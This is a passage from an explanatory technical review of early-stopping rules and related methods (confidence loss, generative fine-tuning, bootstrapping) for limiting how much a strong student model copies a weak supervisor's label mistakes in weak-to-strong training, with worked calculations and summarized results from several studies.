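The student improved on all 21 datasets with room to improve, so weak-label stopping is compatible with consistent gains, at least for this pair of models. But the results do not show that the rule chose good checkpoints. If agreement rose until the end of the third epoch on every dataset, the rule would have kept the last checkpoint each time and had no effect.

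The training method makes the stopping rule's contribution even harder to isolate. By default, EleutherAI's loss included a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions. Burns and colleagues had found that such a term reduced overfitting to the supervisor on language tasks, though EleutherAI saw little effect at its model sizes. If the term did prevent some copying, a stopping rule would have had less left to prevent.

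EleutherAI concludes from the variation between datasets that people supervising superhuman models would need a validation set. Its labels would have to be more reliable than unaided human judgement, because a developer has to verify that a student generalized as intended.

### A small set of trusted answers

Developers can pay experts to check a limited number of answers carefully, then compare checkpoints on those answers. Toner and Storkey mention an earlier noisy-label method, Prestopping, that assumes a small correctly labelled dataset for this purpose. Burns and colleagues apply the same rule using the true labels of a full test set, so their gains indicate roughly the most that a smaller trusted set could achieve.

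A small set gives imprecise scores. For a student with about 75% accuracy, the standard error is about 4.3 points with 100 examples and 1.4 points with 1,000, so 100 examples may be too few to detect the 4-point loss between checkpoints A and B.

Comparing two checkpoints takes fewer examples than these figures suggest, provided that both answer the same questions. Most answers don't change from one checkpoint to the other, so an unusually hard sample lowers both scores by about the same amount and has little effect on the difference. Suppose A and B give different answers to only 60 of the 1,000 questions, with A right on 50 of them and B right on 10. With *n* shared questions, the standard error of the difference is

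√[(0.06 − 0.04²)/*n*].

If the developer tested each checkpoint on a separate sample of *n* questions, it would be

√[(0.78 × 0.22 + 0.74 × 0.26)/*n*].

| Trusted examples | Standard error of one score near 75% | Standard error of the difference, separate samples | Standard error of the difference, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | 6.0 points | 2.4 points |
| 300 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |
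| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |

For a 4-point difference to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about 150 questions if both checkpoints answer the same ones, compared with about 900 per checkpoint if they answer separate samples. Sharing questions reduces the number needed by less when the checkpoints differ on more questions. If they differed on 120 of the 1,000, with the same 4-point gap in accuracy, the developer would need about 300 shared questions.

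Experts can check even fewer questions, because those that both checkpoints answer identically don't affect which one scores higher. The developer could run A and B on 1,000 unlabelled questions, find the 60 on which they differ, and ask experts to check only those. The comparison would be the same as if the experts had checked all 1,000.

These calculations assume that the developer is comparing only two checkpoints. With dozens of candidates, the one that scores best on a small trusted set may have done so by luck. It would be safer to compare a few widely spaced checkpoints and to measure the best one's accuracy on questions that weren't used to select it.

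The trusted questions must also resemble the ones on which the student will copy mistakes. This is a demanding requirement, because people can most easily check the easy questions, where the supervisor makes fewer mistakes. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard:

| Change from checkpoint A to checkpoint B | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
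| Further right answers matched | +8 | +2 | +10 |
| Further wrong answers copied | +5 | +45 | +50 |
| Change in correct answers | +3 | −43 | −40 |

A developer whose trusted set contained only easy questions would find B slightly better. A trusted set therefore works best when checking an answer is slow or expensive but possible. If nobody can check the hard questions at all, the developer has to hope that the student starts losing accuracy on easy and hard questions at about the same time.

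### A step count from smaller models

A developer could instead run the whole experiment on smaller models, using a task whose answers people can check, and record when accuracy on true labels peaks. The larger student would then stop after the same amount of training. This requires no true labels for the larger student's task.

Similarly, Burns and colleagues tuned other training settings for the language tasks only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets, keeping the full GPT-4 model and most of the datasets for testing. That is the right way to check whether a setting carries over to new models and datasets, but they did not choose a stopping step this way.

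The accuracy curves suggest that stopping at a step count copied from small models would often be too late. In reward modelling, accuracy peaked early mainly when the gap between supervisor and student was large, so a developer who tested only small gaps would see no early peak and would train the larger student to the end.

To allow for this, the developer might keep the supervisor fixed, measure the peak for several small students and extend the trend. Suppose students with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the supervisor's pretraining compute reach peak accuracy after 80%, 60% and 40% of an epoch. A straight line through these points, with compute on a log scale, predicts a peak at 20% for a student with 10,000 times the compute, and at zero for one with 100,000 times. The trend would have to level off somewhere, but the developer cannot tell where from the smaller students' results.

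"The same amount of training" is also ambiguous. 900 steps cover 28,800 examples at the batch size of 32 that Burns and colleagues used for language tasks and chess, but 198,000 at the batch size of 220 they used for reward modelling. The learning rate also affects how much the student learns from each example. Stopping at the same training loss might carry over better than stopping at the same step, but the developer would still have to assume that mistakes start to dominate at the same loss.

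The task can matter as much as the model, because the kind of mistakes a supervisor makes affects how soon its student overfits. A task that people can check may therefore be a poor guide to when to stop training on one they can't, even if the supervisor is equally accurate on both.

### Watching the student's predictions change

Some rules from research on noisy labels need no validation labels of any kind. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose one called Label Wave, which tracks how often a network changes its mind about the training examples. After each epoch *t*, it counts the examples whose predicted class differs from the one the network predicted an epoch earlier. This count is called *prediction changes*, or PC. To reduce noise, the method averages the latest *k* counts:

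PC′(*t*) = [PC(*t*) + PC(*t* − 1) + … + PC(*t* − *k* + 1)] / *k*.

The rule saves the model whenever this average reaches a new low. If the average then fails to improve for a set number of checks, called the patience, training stops and the developer returns to the saved model. If the averages after each epoch were 900, 600, 450, 400, 430 and 480, a rule with a patience of two would stop after the sixth epoch and return the model from the fourth.

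The rule is based on a pattern that Yuan and colleagues observed in image networks. At first, the network learns simple patterns, its predictions become more stable and its test error falls. When it begins to fit the wrong labels, its predictions for other images are disturbed too, so both prediction changes and test error rise. After this point, for more than half of the correctly labelled images, the network could no longer give the correct answer consistently over eight epochs. Later, it memorizes the individual labels and its predictions stabilize again. Label Wave is meant to detect the boundary between the first two stages.

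Yuan and colleagues compared the accuracy of the selected model with the best accuracy reached at any point during training. The gap was below one percentage point in every setting they tabulated, including these:

| Training data | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy with Label Wave |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% of labels wrong in ways that depend on the image | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10, labelled by people, about 40% wrong | 76.2% | 76.0% |
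| Clothing1M shopping images | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| News articles | 42.6% | 42.1% |

The size of these gaps is uncertain because in two other settings, the model that Label Wave selected has a higher reported accuracy than the supposed maximum. That cannot happen within a single training run, so the two accuracies probably come from different runs or contain an error. Still, the gaps are small across many networks, datasets and error rates.

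Label Wave also beat the usual method of holding out part of the noisy training data for validation. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, it reached 81.6% accuracy, while holding out 5% of the data gave 80.3% and holding out 30% gave 77.4%. Much of this advantage comes from training on more data, which matters less in weak-to-strong fine-tuning because the supervisor can label extra examples for validation. Yuan and colleagues also report that prediction changes identified good checkpoints more precisely than validation accuracy when both rules used the same images.

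Label Wave depends on wrong labels disrupting the student's other predictions. Random errors do this because they contradict the labels of similar examples, but a systematic error might not. Suppose the student moves from checkpoint A to checkpoint B over ten checks, changing 60 of its 1,000 answers at a steady rate of six per check. If its other changes fell from 40 to 20 per check, the total would fall from 46 to 26. Label Wave would then let training continue while accuracy dropped by 4 points.

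Yuan and colleagues say that the method does not apply when there is little or no label noise, or when training has no stage in which wrong labels destabilize the network. They add that early stopping may then be unnecessary. That is reasonable for isolated errors, but a student that learns its supervisor's mistakes smoothly could have no unstable stage and still benefit from stopping early.

The rule would also need adjusting for language models. Yuan and colleagues' basic method compares whole epochs, but a strong student may peak before the first epoch ends. Their algorithm can check every *n* steps instead, and they obtained useful results from subsets of the training data. A developer could record the student's answers to a fixed set of questions at each checkpoint. But fine-tuning often lowers the learning rate during training, which tends to reduce prediction changes whether or not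 the student is copying mistakes. Yuan and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in their basic setup, so their results do not show how well the rule works when the rate falls.

### Stopping parts of the network at different times

A single stopping point may be a poor compromise if wrong labels harm some parts of a network sooner than others. In *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested whether this happens by training an image network on noisy labels for different lengths of time. They then froze the network up to a chosen layer, reset the later layers and retrained those on correct labels. The accuracy after retraining showed how useful the frozen layers still were.

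The layers near the output reached their best accuracy after fewer epochs and then declined more sharply. The layers near the input were more robust. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the training signal starting at the output and reaching the earliest layers last.

Their method, *progressive early stopping*, uses the difference. For CIFAR-10, it has three steps:

1. Train the whole network for 25 epochs, then freeze the early layers.
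2. Reset all the later layers to random values, train them for 7 epochs and freeze the middle block.
3. Reset the final layer and train it for 5 epochs.

The resets discard what the later layers learned from the wrong labels, while the early layers keep the benefit of longer training. The table compares this method with stopping the whole network after 25 epochs.

| Wrong labels in CIFAR-10 | Whole network stopped at 25 epochs | Progressive early stopping |
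|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 82.6% | 85.9% |
| 50%, random | 70.8% | 75.9% |
| 45%, always moved to one neighbouring class | 60.6% | 62.4% |
| 20%, dependent on the image | 84.4% | 86.6% |
| 40%, dependent on the image | 74.7% | 77.1% |

The method improved average accuracy in every case, though the standard deviations in the third row were 5.6 and 2.3 points, so that gain could easily be due to chance. The comparison uses a fixed stop at 25 epochs rather than the best stop for each kind of error, so better timing alone might have produced some of the improvement.

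Progressive early stopping requires a developer to choose three stopping times instead of one. Bai and colleagues name these extra settings as the main limitation of their method, and Toner and Storkey question how a developer could choose them well without correctly labelled data. In their main experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues held out 10% of the noisy data for validation. Doing the same in weak-to-strong training would again reward copied mistakes.

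Some evidence suggests that the settings carry over between kinds of error. Bai and colleagues used the same epoch counts for every kind of error within each dataset, and found that 7 epochs for the second step and 5 for the third worked well throughout. But the first step's epoch count varied between datasets, and they did not test whether the settings carry over to a much larger network.

Resetting a pretrained language model's later layers to random values would erase part of what it learned in pretraining. A developer could instead restore those layers to their pretrained values and train them again for a shorter time. This would help only if the supervisor's mistakes affected mainly the later layers. A word-overlap rule might rely on features that pretraining had already built into the early layers, in which case even a briefly trained final layer could use the rule.

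### What has been tested on a weak model's labels

There is much less evidence from language models than from image classifiers. The table gives the most relevant experiment on labels from a weaker model, or the closest substitute.

| Stopping rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agreement with held-out weak labels | Burns and colleagues measured its effect on language tasks, and EleutherAI used it without measuring its effect |
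| Accuracy on a trusted set | Burns and colleagues tested it only with a full test set, which they also used to report the result |
| Step count from smaller models | Burns and colleagues carried over other settings, but not a stopping step |
| Prediction changes | Yuan and colleagues tested it on artificial, human and web-derived label errors, mostly in images |
| Different times for different layers | Bai and colleagues tested it on images with artificial errors and on shopping images |

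Recent weak-to-strong research has focused more on choosing labels than on choosing when to stop. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses some true labels to train the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question. The strong model then trains on its own answer if it predicts that it can, and on a weak label otherwise. The method relies on these predictions staying accurate on new and harder questions, much as a stopping rule based on easy trusted questions relies on still working for harder ones.

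Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, score each weak label for how reliable it seems and use the scores to filter the training data. They report that students trained this way matched, and sometimes surpassed, students trained on true labels in tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games.

Filtering the validation set in the same way may not fix weak-label stopping, even if the filter is perfect. In the example with checkpoints A and B, removing all 300 wrong labels leaves the 700 questions that the supervisor answered correctly. A matches 640 of those labels and B matches 650, so the rule still picks B. A outperforms B only on the questions that the filter removed, so the developer would need the right answers to at least some of them to choose correctly.

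## When does stopping early fail?

Early stopping can only select from the checkpoints a training run produces. If no checkpoint is better than the last, even perfectly timed stopping doesn't help. When a better checkpoint does exist, it may still be worse on rare cases, or come at a step that nobody could have predicted from earlier runs.

### Mistakes that are as easy to learn as the task

Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with small classifiers in which they controlled how easily the student could copy its supervisor. They passed questions from SciQ, a set of science questions, through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded the features, the numbers the model used to represent each question. Supervisors and students were linear classifiers on these features. Each supervisor used only the first few features, and its student used those plus others, so the student could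 reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The supervisors learned from 10,000 examples with true labels, then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

| Errors in the training labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own mistakes | The student barely improved on its supervisor, and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right |
| The same number of random errors | The student was much more accurate than its labels |
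| The mistakes of a supervisor with 300 features, plus random errors | The student was about as accurate as the 300-feature supervisor |

In the mixed case, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues didn't stop these classifiers early, so their results don't show whether an earlier checkpoint was better. The student did well without early stopping when the errors were random. If the student can copy the mistakes, stopping early helps only when it learns the task before it learns to copy them.

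A calculation based on the model that Oliveira and Paquette analyse shows how much this order matters. In their model, the student learns each component of its supervisor's answers at a separate speed ψ. After training time *t*, it has reproduced a share 1 − e^(−ψ*t*) of that component. Suppose the supervisor's answers consist of the true pattern, with strength 1, and an unrelated false pattern, with strength 0.3. The supervisor's squared error is then 0.3² = 0.09, and the student's is

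e^(−2ψ₁*t*) + 0.09 (1 − e^(−ψ₂*t*))²,

where ψ₁ is the speed for the true pattern and ψ₂ the speed for the false one. The first term is the part of the truth that the student has not learned yet, and the second is the part of the mistake that it has copied.

| Training time | Student's error if it learns the truth faster (ψ₁ = 1, ψ₂ = 0.01) | Student's error if it learns the mistake faster (ψ₁ = 0.01, ψ₂ = 1) |
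|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When the student learns the truth faster than it learns the supervisor's mistake, stopping at time 5 removes almost all of the error. If the two speeds are swapped, by time 5 the student has copied nearly the whole mistake and learned only about 5% of the truth. Its error then falls towards the supervisor's error of 0.09 but never below it, so the student doesn't beat the supervisor at any stopping time.

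If the student learns the truth and the mistake at the same speed, the lowest possible error is about 0.083, slightly below the supervisor's 0.09. In this example, some stopping time beats the supervisor whenever the student learns the truth more than half as fast as the mistake, but the gain is tiny near that limit.

In Oliveira and Paquette's full model, the order is usually favourable, because the supervisor's mistakes lie mostly in complicated components that the student learns slowly. They also prove a limit on what stopping can achieve with a poor supervisor. If the target has a total strength of 1, the student's squared error is at least the square of the supervisor's, whenever training stops. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could therefore have a student with an error of 0.01, but if the supervisor's error is 0.9, the student's is at least 0.81. (The two-pattern example can beat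 this limit because its supervisor has learned the true pattern perfectly, which a supervisor limited by its size could not do.)

Nobody has measured these speeds for the mistakes of a real language model. The closest evidence is from Burns and colleagues, whose student models overfit much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest questions, probably because question length is an easy feature to use.

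A wrong label can be easier to learn than the right one. In *Late Stopping*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) gave 40% of CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels, then ranked all the images by how soon a network learned their labels. Mislabelled images that their method failed to remove had an average rank of about 22,300 with the wrong labels and about 28,500 with the right ones, so the network learned the wrong labels sooner.

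Many of the mislabelled images that the method missed resembled typical members of the wrong class. The method missed them because the network had learned their wrong labels early, so they are a selected group and do not show how common such images are. The wrong labels here matched the images' appearance only by chance. A weak supervisor is more likely to make mistakes of this kind, because it chooses its wrong answers based on the input.

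### Correct cases that the student learns late

Stopping early also prevents the student from learning any correct labels it would have learned later. This would not matter if the student learned every correct label before any wrong one. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that this happens in an idealised model. At some point in training, the loss is at most log 2 on every correctly labelled example and at least log 2 on every wrongly labelled one. In a yes-or-no task, log 2 is the loss when the network gives the label a probability of 50%, so at that point the network favours the true answer on every training example.

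The language models in *Reason to Rote* came close to this ideal. By step 4,000, they gave the correct sum for nearly all the addition problems that had wrong training answers. But a single procedure solves every addition problem, so the task has few unusual cases that a model must learn separately.

Most natural datasets have many such cases. Yuan and colleagues point out that networks learn difficult or rare examples late even when the labels are correct. To measure the order in which a network learns images, they counted an image as learned once the network had predicted its given label for a set number of epochs in a row. They ranked 45,000 images, of which 27,000 had correct labels.

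| Training data, with 40% of labels wrong | Wrong labels among the first 25,000 learned | Correct labels among the last 15,000 learned |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 6% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, errors that depend on the image | 18% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100, random errors | 5% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100, errors that depend on the image | 16% | 22% |

With random errors, the order of learning separates right labels from wrong ones quite well. It is much less reliable with errors that depend on the image, which are closer to a weak supervisor's. With such errors on CIFAR-10, the first 25,000 labels learned included about 4,600 wrong ones, while the last 15,000 included about 3,200 correct ones. Whenever training stops, the network will have learned some wrong labels and missed some correct ones.

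Stopping early may reduce average accuracy only slightly, however. Yuan and colleagues' method trains a network for a long time, removes the labels it learned last and starts again with a new network. On CIFAR-100 with image-dependent errors, it kept about 24,000 of the 27,000 correct labels, compared with 20,800 for the best competing method. Its test accuracy was only 0.9 points higher, at 59.3%, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.3 points. The methods differ in other ways too, and Yuan and colleagues did not compare theirs with the best checkpoint of an ordinary run, so the figures give only a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by stopping early.

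Average accuracy can also hide a large loss on rare cases. Suppose a test set has 900 common questions and 100 rare ones:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on common questions | 80% | 77% |
| Accuracy on rare questions | 30% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 75.0% | 74.3% |

True-label stopping would select the earlier checkpoint, even though it answers 20 fewer of the 100 rare questions correctly. If the rare questions were about dangerous requests, a developer might prefer the later checkpoint. Oliveira and Paquette describe a similar conflict in their model, where different components of a target can require incompatible stopping times.

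Training for longer does not always help with rare cases, though. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* tested this by removing most examples of one class from a named-entity dataset. BERT needed at least 25 examples of the class to start recognising it in new text, and its performance levelled off at about 100. With fewer examples, it tended to fit them earlier in training but did worse on new text. The main obstacle seems to have been the shortage of examples, not the length of training.

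### A stopping step that does not carry over

The best step also depends on how the developer trains the student. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, derive this dependence for linear regression with many more examples than features. When the steps are small, each feature contributes approximately

*A* e^(−2*vt*) + *B* (1 − e^(−*vt*))²

to the error after *t* steps. Here *A* measures how much the feature really matters, *B* is the variance of the label noise divided by the number of examples, and *v* is the learning rate multiplied by the feature's variance. The formula has the same form as the two-pattern calculation with equal speeds. The contribution is smallest at

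*t* = ln(1 + *A*/*B*) / *v*.

Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps to the best stopping point. Noisier labels make that point come earlier. If *A* is 1, raising *B* from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the logarithm from 4.6 to 2.4, so the best stopping point comes after about half as many steps. More training examples delay it by reducing *B*, but only if the noise is random, because a supervisor's systematic mistakes do not average out as the dataset grows.

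The formula assumes that each step uses the whole dataset. In ordinary fine-tuning, batch size also matters, because smaller batches make the updates fluctuate more.

A less obvious problem is that changing the planned length of a run changes the learning rate at each step. The rate usually rises during a short warm-up and then falls until the planned end of training. In the BERT experiments, the warm-up took the first 10% of the run. Burns and colleagues similarly increased the weight of their confidence term over the first 20% of training, so that weight also depends on the planned length.

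Suppose the learning rate rises to its peak over the first 10% of a run and then falls in a straight line to zero. A run halted at step 500 will then differ from one planned to last 500 steps:

| | Planned for 1,000 steps, halted at 500 | Planned for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Length of warm-up | 100 steps | 50 steps |
| Learning rate at step 500 | 56% of the peak | Zero |
| Sum of the learning rates so far, in multiples of the peak | 361 | 250 |

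In Heckel and Yilmaz's linear model, progress on each feature depends approximately on the sum of the learning rates. The halted run has therefore gone about 44% further, roughly as far as a run planned for 720 steps. It has also missed the final small updates, when random fluctuations from individual batches tend to average out.

A developer who finds that step 500 of a long run gave the best student should keep that checkpoint, because training a new student on a 500-step plan would change the learning-rate schedule and could give a different result. Later checkpoints usually benefit from the lower learning rate, so if accuracy falls anyway, the student is probably learning something harmful.

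The exact stopping point matters less during a long plateau like BERT's settling phase, when its validation score with 30% random label errors was only 0.9% lower than with correct labels. The real label errors in *NoiseBench* produced no such plateau, so the stopping point may matter much more when the errors come from a weak supervisor.

### When error rises and then falls again

The usual patience rule stops training after error has risen for long enough, but error can still fall to a new low afterwards. Heckel and Yilmaz showed this by training a five-layer image network and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label errors. In both cases, test error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called *epoch-wise double descent*.

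Their linear model explains how this can happen. Each feature's contribution to the error falls and then rises, but at different times. In their two-feature example, both features matter equally, but the second has a much smaller variance, and its contribution reaches its minimum about 45 times later. The total error rises after the network has learned the first feature and begun to fit noise with it, then falls again as the network learns the second.

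In the five-layer network, the final layer learned faster than the layers before it. Giving it a smaller learning rate removed the second descent and let early stopping reach a lower error. In ResNet-18, the later half of the layers learned faster, and slowing them removed the double descent there too. The layers needed different amounts of training, so a single stopping point had been a compromise between them. Bai and colleagues found much the same when they froze layers at different times.

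If error falls, rises and then falls again, a patience rule may stop training during the rise and return the checkpoint from the first low point. This loses accuracy if the second low point is lower. Waiting longer would be safer only if the developer had a validation score that could show the second improvement, and agreement with the supervisor might not show it.

It is unclear whether double descent occurs in weak-to-strong fine-tuning. Heckel and Yilmaz studied random errors in networks without pretraining. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with small networks, students with abundant weak labels often settled at or below the supervisor's accuracy. A second improvement is possible only if the student still has something useful to learn, such as the rare correct cases. If only the supervisor's mistakes remain, more training will make the student worse.

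### Models that can already predict people

The most serious concern is that a future model supervised by people might have no period in which it learns the task before it learns to copy the mistakes. If it is as good at predicting people as Burns and colleagues expect, it may already represent both the true answer to a question and the answer a person would give. Human labels match the person's answer perfectly, including where the person is wrong. Researchers call a model that learns to give the person's answer a *human simulator*.

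A simple calculation shows why this could make early stopping useless from the start of training. Suppose a person labels 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. The student has one feature for the true answer and another for the person's answer, each equal to +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". It starts by giving every label a probability of 50%.

| Feature | Labels it matches | Labels it contradicts | Difference |
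|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Person's answer | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Each feature's weight initially grows in proportion to the difference, so for features of equal size, the weight for the person's answer grows 2.5 times as fast. A feature's size affects both how fast its weight grows and how much that weight changes the prediction, so the feature for the true answer would need to be about 1.6 times as large to affect the student's predictions equally at first. If it were much larger than that, the student could still learn the true answer first, and stopping early could help.

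Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of this concern by adding a sentence to every question that stated whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The student could then imitate the supervisor just by repeating that verdict. The average PGR fell to 0.2%, compared with about 20% on the original tasks, so very easy imitation can remove almost the entire gain. But a real model would have to predict the human's answer instead of reading it, and would do so imperfectly. Burns and colleagues also do not report whether an earlier checkpoint of these students did better.

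Some evidence goes against the concern. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes, and fine-tuning on weak labels did not seem to erase what the student knew. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers with true labels on the student's internal features. The classifiers' average accuracy rose from 72% before the student was fine-tuned on weak labels to 78% afterwards, so the correct answers had become easier to extract. However, this measurement needs true labels and doesn't show that the student would give those answers itself.

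Neither result is strong evidence about human supervisors, because the students had not been pretrained to predict small models. A 2025 post on the forum GreaterWrong suggests that a student may need to be far more capable than its supervisor to imitate it exactly, just as a computer must be much more powerful than an old games console to emulate it. If so, larger students might agree less with their supervisors at first, then copy them more closely beyond some size. The post also argues that imitation would be easier if the supervisor's own outputs were common in the pretraining data, as human writing already is. The argument is plausible, but the post gives no measurements of how large the capability gap would have to be.

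A more direct test would use labels from people whose mistakes the experimenter can check. Burns and colleagues suggest having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest available models. If accuracy on true labels still rose before it fell, early stopping might work with human supervisors. The test could still overstate how well it works with adult supervisors, because pretraining data probably contains much less writing by young children than by adults, so a model may be worse at predicting children's mistakes.

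## How does stopping early compare with other ways to limit copied mistakes?

Early stopping ends training on the supervisor's labels at a chosen point. Other methods change the loss function, prepare the student before it sees any weak labels, penalize large parameters or remove doubtful labels. If one of them kept the student from copying mistakes, accuracy would fall less toward the end of training, so stopping at the wrong time would do less harm. Of the methods Burns and colleagues tested, the confidence loss comes closest to doing this.

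### The confidence loss

The *confidence loss* rewards the student for being sure of its own answer, even when its supervisor disagrees. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the supervisor's probability of "yes" and *q* the student's. Let *h* be the student's own answer rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The loss is

(1 − α) CE(*p*, *q*) + α CE(*h*, *q*),

where CE is the usual cross-entropy between a label and the student's prediction. The weight α starts at zero and rises in a straight line over the first 20% of training. It then stays at 0.5, or at 0.75 for the largest students.

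This is the same as training on one blended label, (1 − α)*p* + α*h*, where *p* is the supervisor's probability and *h* is the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%, then *p* is 0.3 and *h* is 1.

| Weight α | Blended label | Push on the student's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Down, with strength 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 47.5% | Down, with strength 0.33 |
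| 0.5 | 65% | Down, with strength 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 82.5% | Up, with strength 0.03 |

Plain training (α = 0) would move a student that answers "yes" towards its supervisor's "no". At α = 0.5, the student becomes less sure but can keep answering "yes". At α = 0.75, it becomes slightly more confident in "yes".

If the rounding cutoff is 50%, the blended label can never contradict the student's answer once α reaches 0.5, however confident the supervisor is, though updates from other questions can still change that answer. In this simplified case, the loss works rather like a gradual version of early stopping, because the supervisor can overturn the student's answers early in training but loses most of that ability as training continues.

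Burns and colleagues set the cutoff so that exactly half of each batch rounds to "yes", rather than at a fixed 50%, because they had balanced the two classes in their datasets. On a task where only 10 of every 100 correct answers are "yes", this rule would round at least 40 of the 100 the wrong way, so a developer would have to estimate the proportion of "yes" answers from the supervisor's predictions. The adjustment had little effect in most of their runs but improved a few considerably. It is practical only for tasks with a small number of possible answers.

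### How much the loss reduces the importance of timing

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Stopping at the best possible time under the plain loss would probably have raised it to only about 40%. The confidence loss also needed no true labels during training.

The confidence loss also made it matter less when training stopped. For pairs with a large supervisor-student gap, true-label stopping beat weak-label stopping by 15 points of PGR under the plain loss, but by only about 5 points under the confidence loss. Students trained with the confidence loss also agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few settings, a student agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

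The fall from 15 points to 5 may partly reflect how little of the gap was left to recover. A student with a PGR of 25% has 75 points left to gain, and 15 points is a fifth of that. A student at 80% has 20 points left, and 5 points is a quarter of that. The comparison is rough, because the PGR figures are for one pair of models and the stopping figures are for several, but it suggests that poor timing could still account for a similar share of the remaining loss.

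Some of the timing problem remains, because someone still has to choose how quickly α rises. If it rises too late, the student may already have learned its supervisor's mistakes, and the loss will then reinforce them. If it rises too early, the student may not yet have learned what the task is. Burns and colleagues could check their settings against true labels, but a developer without such labels would have to hope that the same settings suit a new task.

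### When the student is confidently wrong

The confidence loss does not use the true answer. If the correct answer in the example were "no", the calculation would be the same, and the student would keep or strengthen its mistake even though the supervisor's label was correct. The method helps only if the student is right more often than its supervisor when they disagree.

Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small, and that on some datasets it helped little or did harm. When the student and supervisor make the same mistake, both parts of the loss reinforce it.

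The confidence loss also gave little protection when copying was extremely easy. When every question included the supervisor's verdict, average PGR with the loss was 4.6% (±10.8 points), compared with roughly 80% on the original tasks. A few tasks did show a real gain.

Burns and colleagues tried several alternatives, one of which multiplied the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescaled the results to add up to one. In the example, "yes" scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and "no" scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the new label is 63% "yes". This method beat plain training on two language tasks in early tests, but did much worse than the main confidence loss. It might be easier to adapt to tasks where the model writes text, because it does not depend on the other examples in the batch.

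### Generative fine-tuning and smaller steps

For reward modelling, the most successful method was what Burns and colleagues call *generative fine-tuning*. Before giving the student any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of all the candidate replies in the data, ignoring which ones people preferred. This is meant to make the features relevant to the task more prominent, so that weak labels can draw them out more easily.

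The extra training raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. The ceiling model received the same training, so a better starting model doesn't fully explain the gain. PGR still improved when the supervisors received the training as well.

Combining generative fine-tuning with true-label stopping brought PGR to about 30–40%, compared with roughly 10% for plain training. True-label stopping alone added about 5 points, so most of the improvement came from generative fine-tuning, though stopping still contributed. Unlike the confidence loss, generative fine-tuning did not appear to make timing less important. It gave the student a better starting point, but the student could still lose accuracy by training for too long.

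The 30–40% figure depends on using true labels to choose the checkpoint, and the gain from generative fine-tuning may also be slightly overstated. The fine-tuning text included replies that people had rated worst, so it did not directly reveal their preferences. But some replies came from people or stronger models, and these could have taught the student something that its weak supervisor could not.

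Burns and colleagues also tried to avoid large supervisor-student gaps with *bootstrapping*. The weak supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which labels new examples for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. They used two intermediate models. Bootstrapping could in principle help with the timing of early stopping, since when the gap was small, accuracy usually rose until the end of training.

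Bootstrapping worked well on chess, especially for the largest students, but gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. The reward modelling result fits poorly with the idea that large gaps between supervisor and student cause most of the damage, because students with large gaps clearly lost accuracy late in training on that task. An intermediate model may avoid a late fall in accuracy and still pass on many of its supervisor's mistakes.

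### General-purpose regularization

*Regularization* means any technique that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Several standard techniques failed to improve weak-to-strong training in early experiments by Burns and colleagues:

| Technique | How it restricts the student | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay | Pulls the parameters towards zero | No significant improvement |
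| Dropout | Randomly switches off parts of the network during training | No significant improvement |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Limits each layer's update to a low-rank matrix | No improvement at any rank tried |
| Weight averaging | Uses a running average of the parameters | No improvement |

In one experiment, adding random errors to the weak labels made the student match its supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but did not make it more accurate. Reducing imitation is therefore not enough on its own, because a method that does so can also make the student worse at copying correct answers.

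Burns and colleagues say that they did not tune each of these techniques optimally, and that better tuning might make some of them work. They add that regularization might matter more for a student that can fit the weak labels well, which their student could not do.

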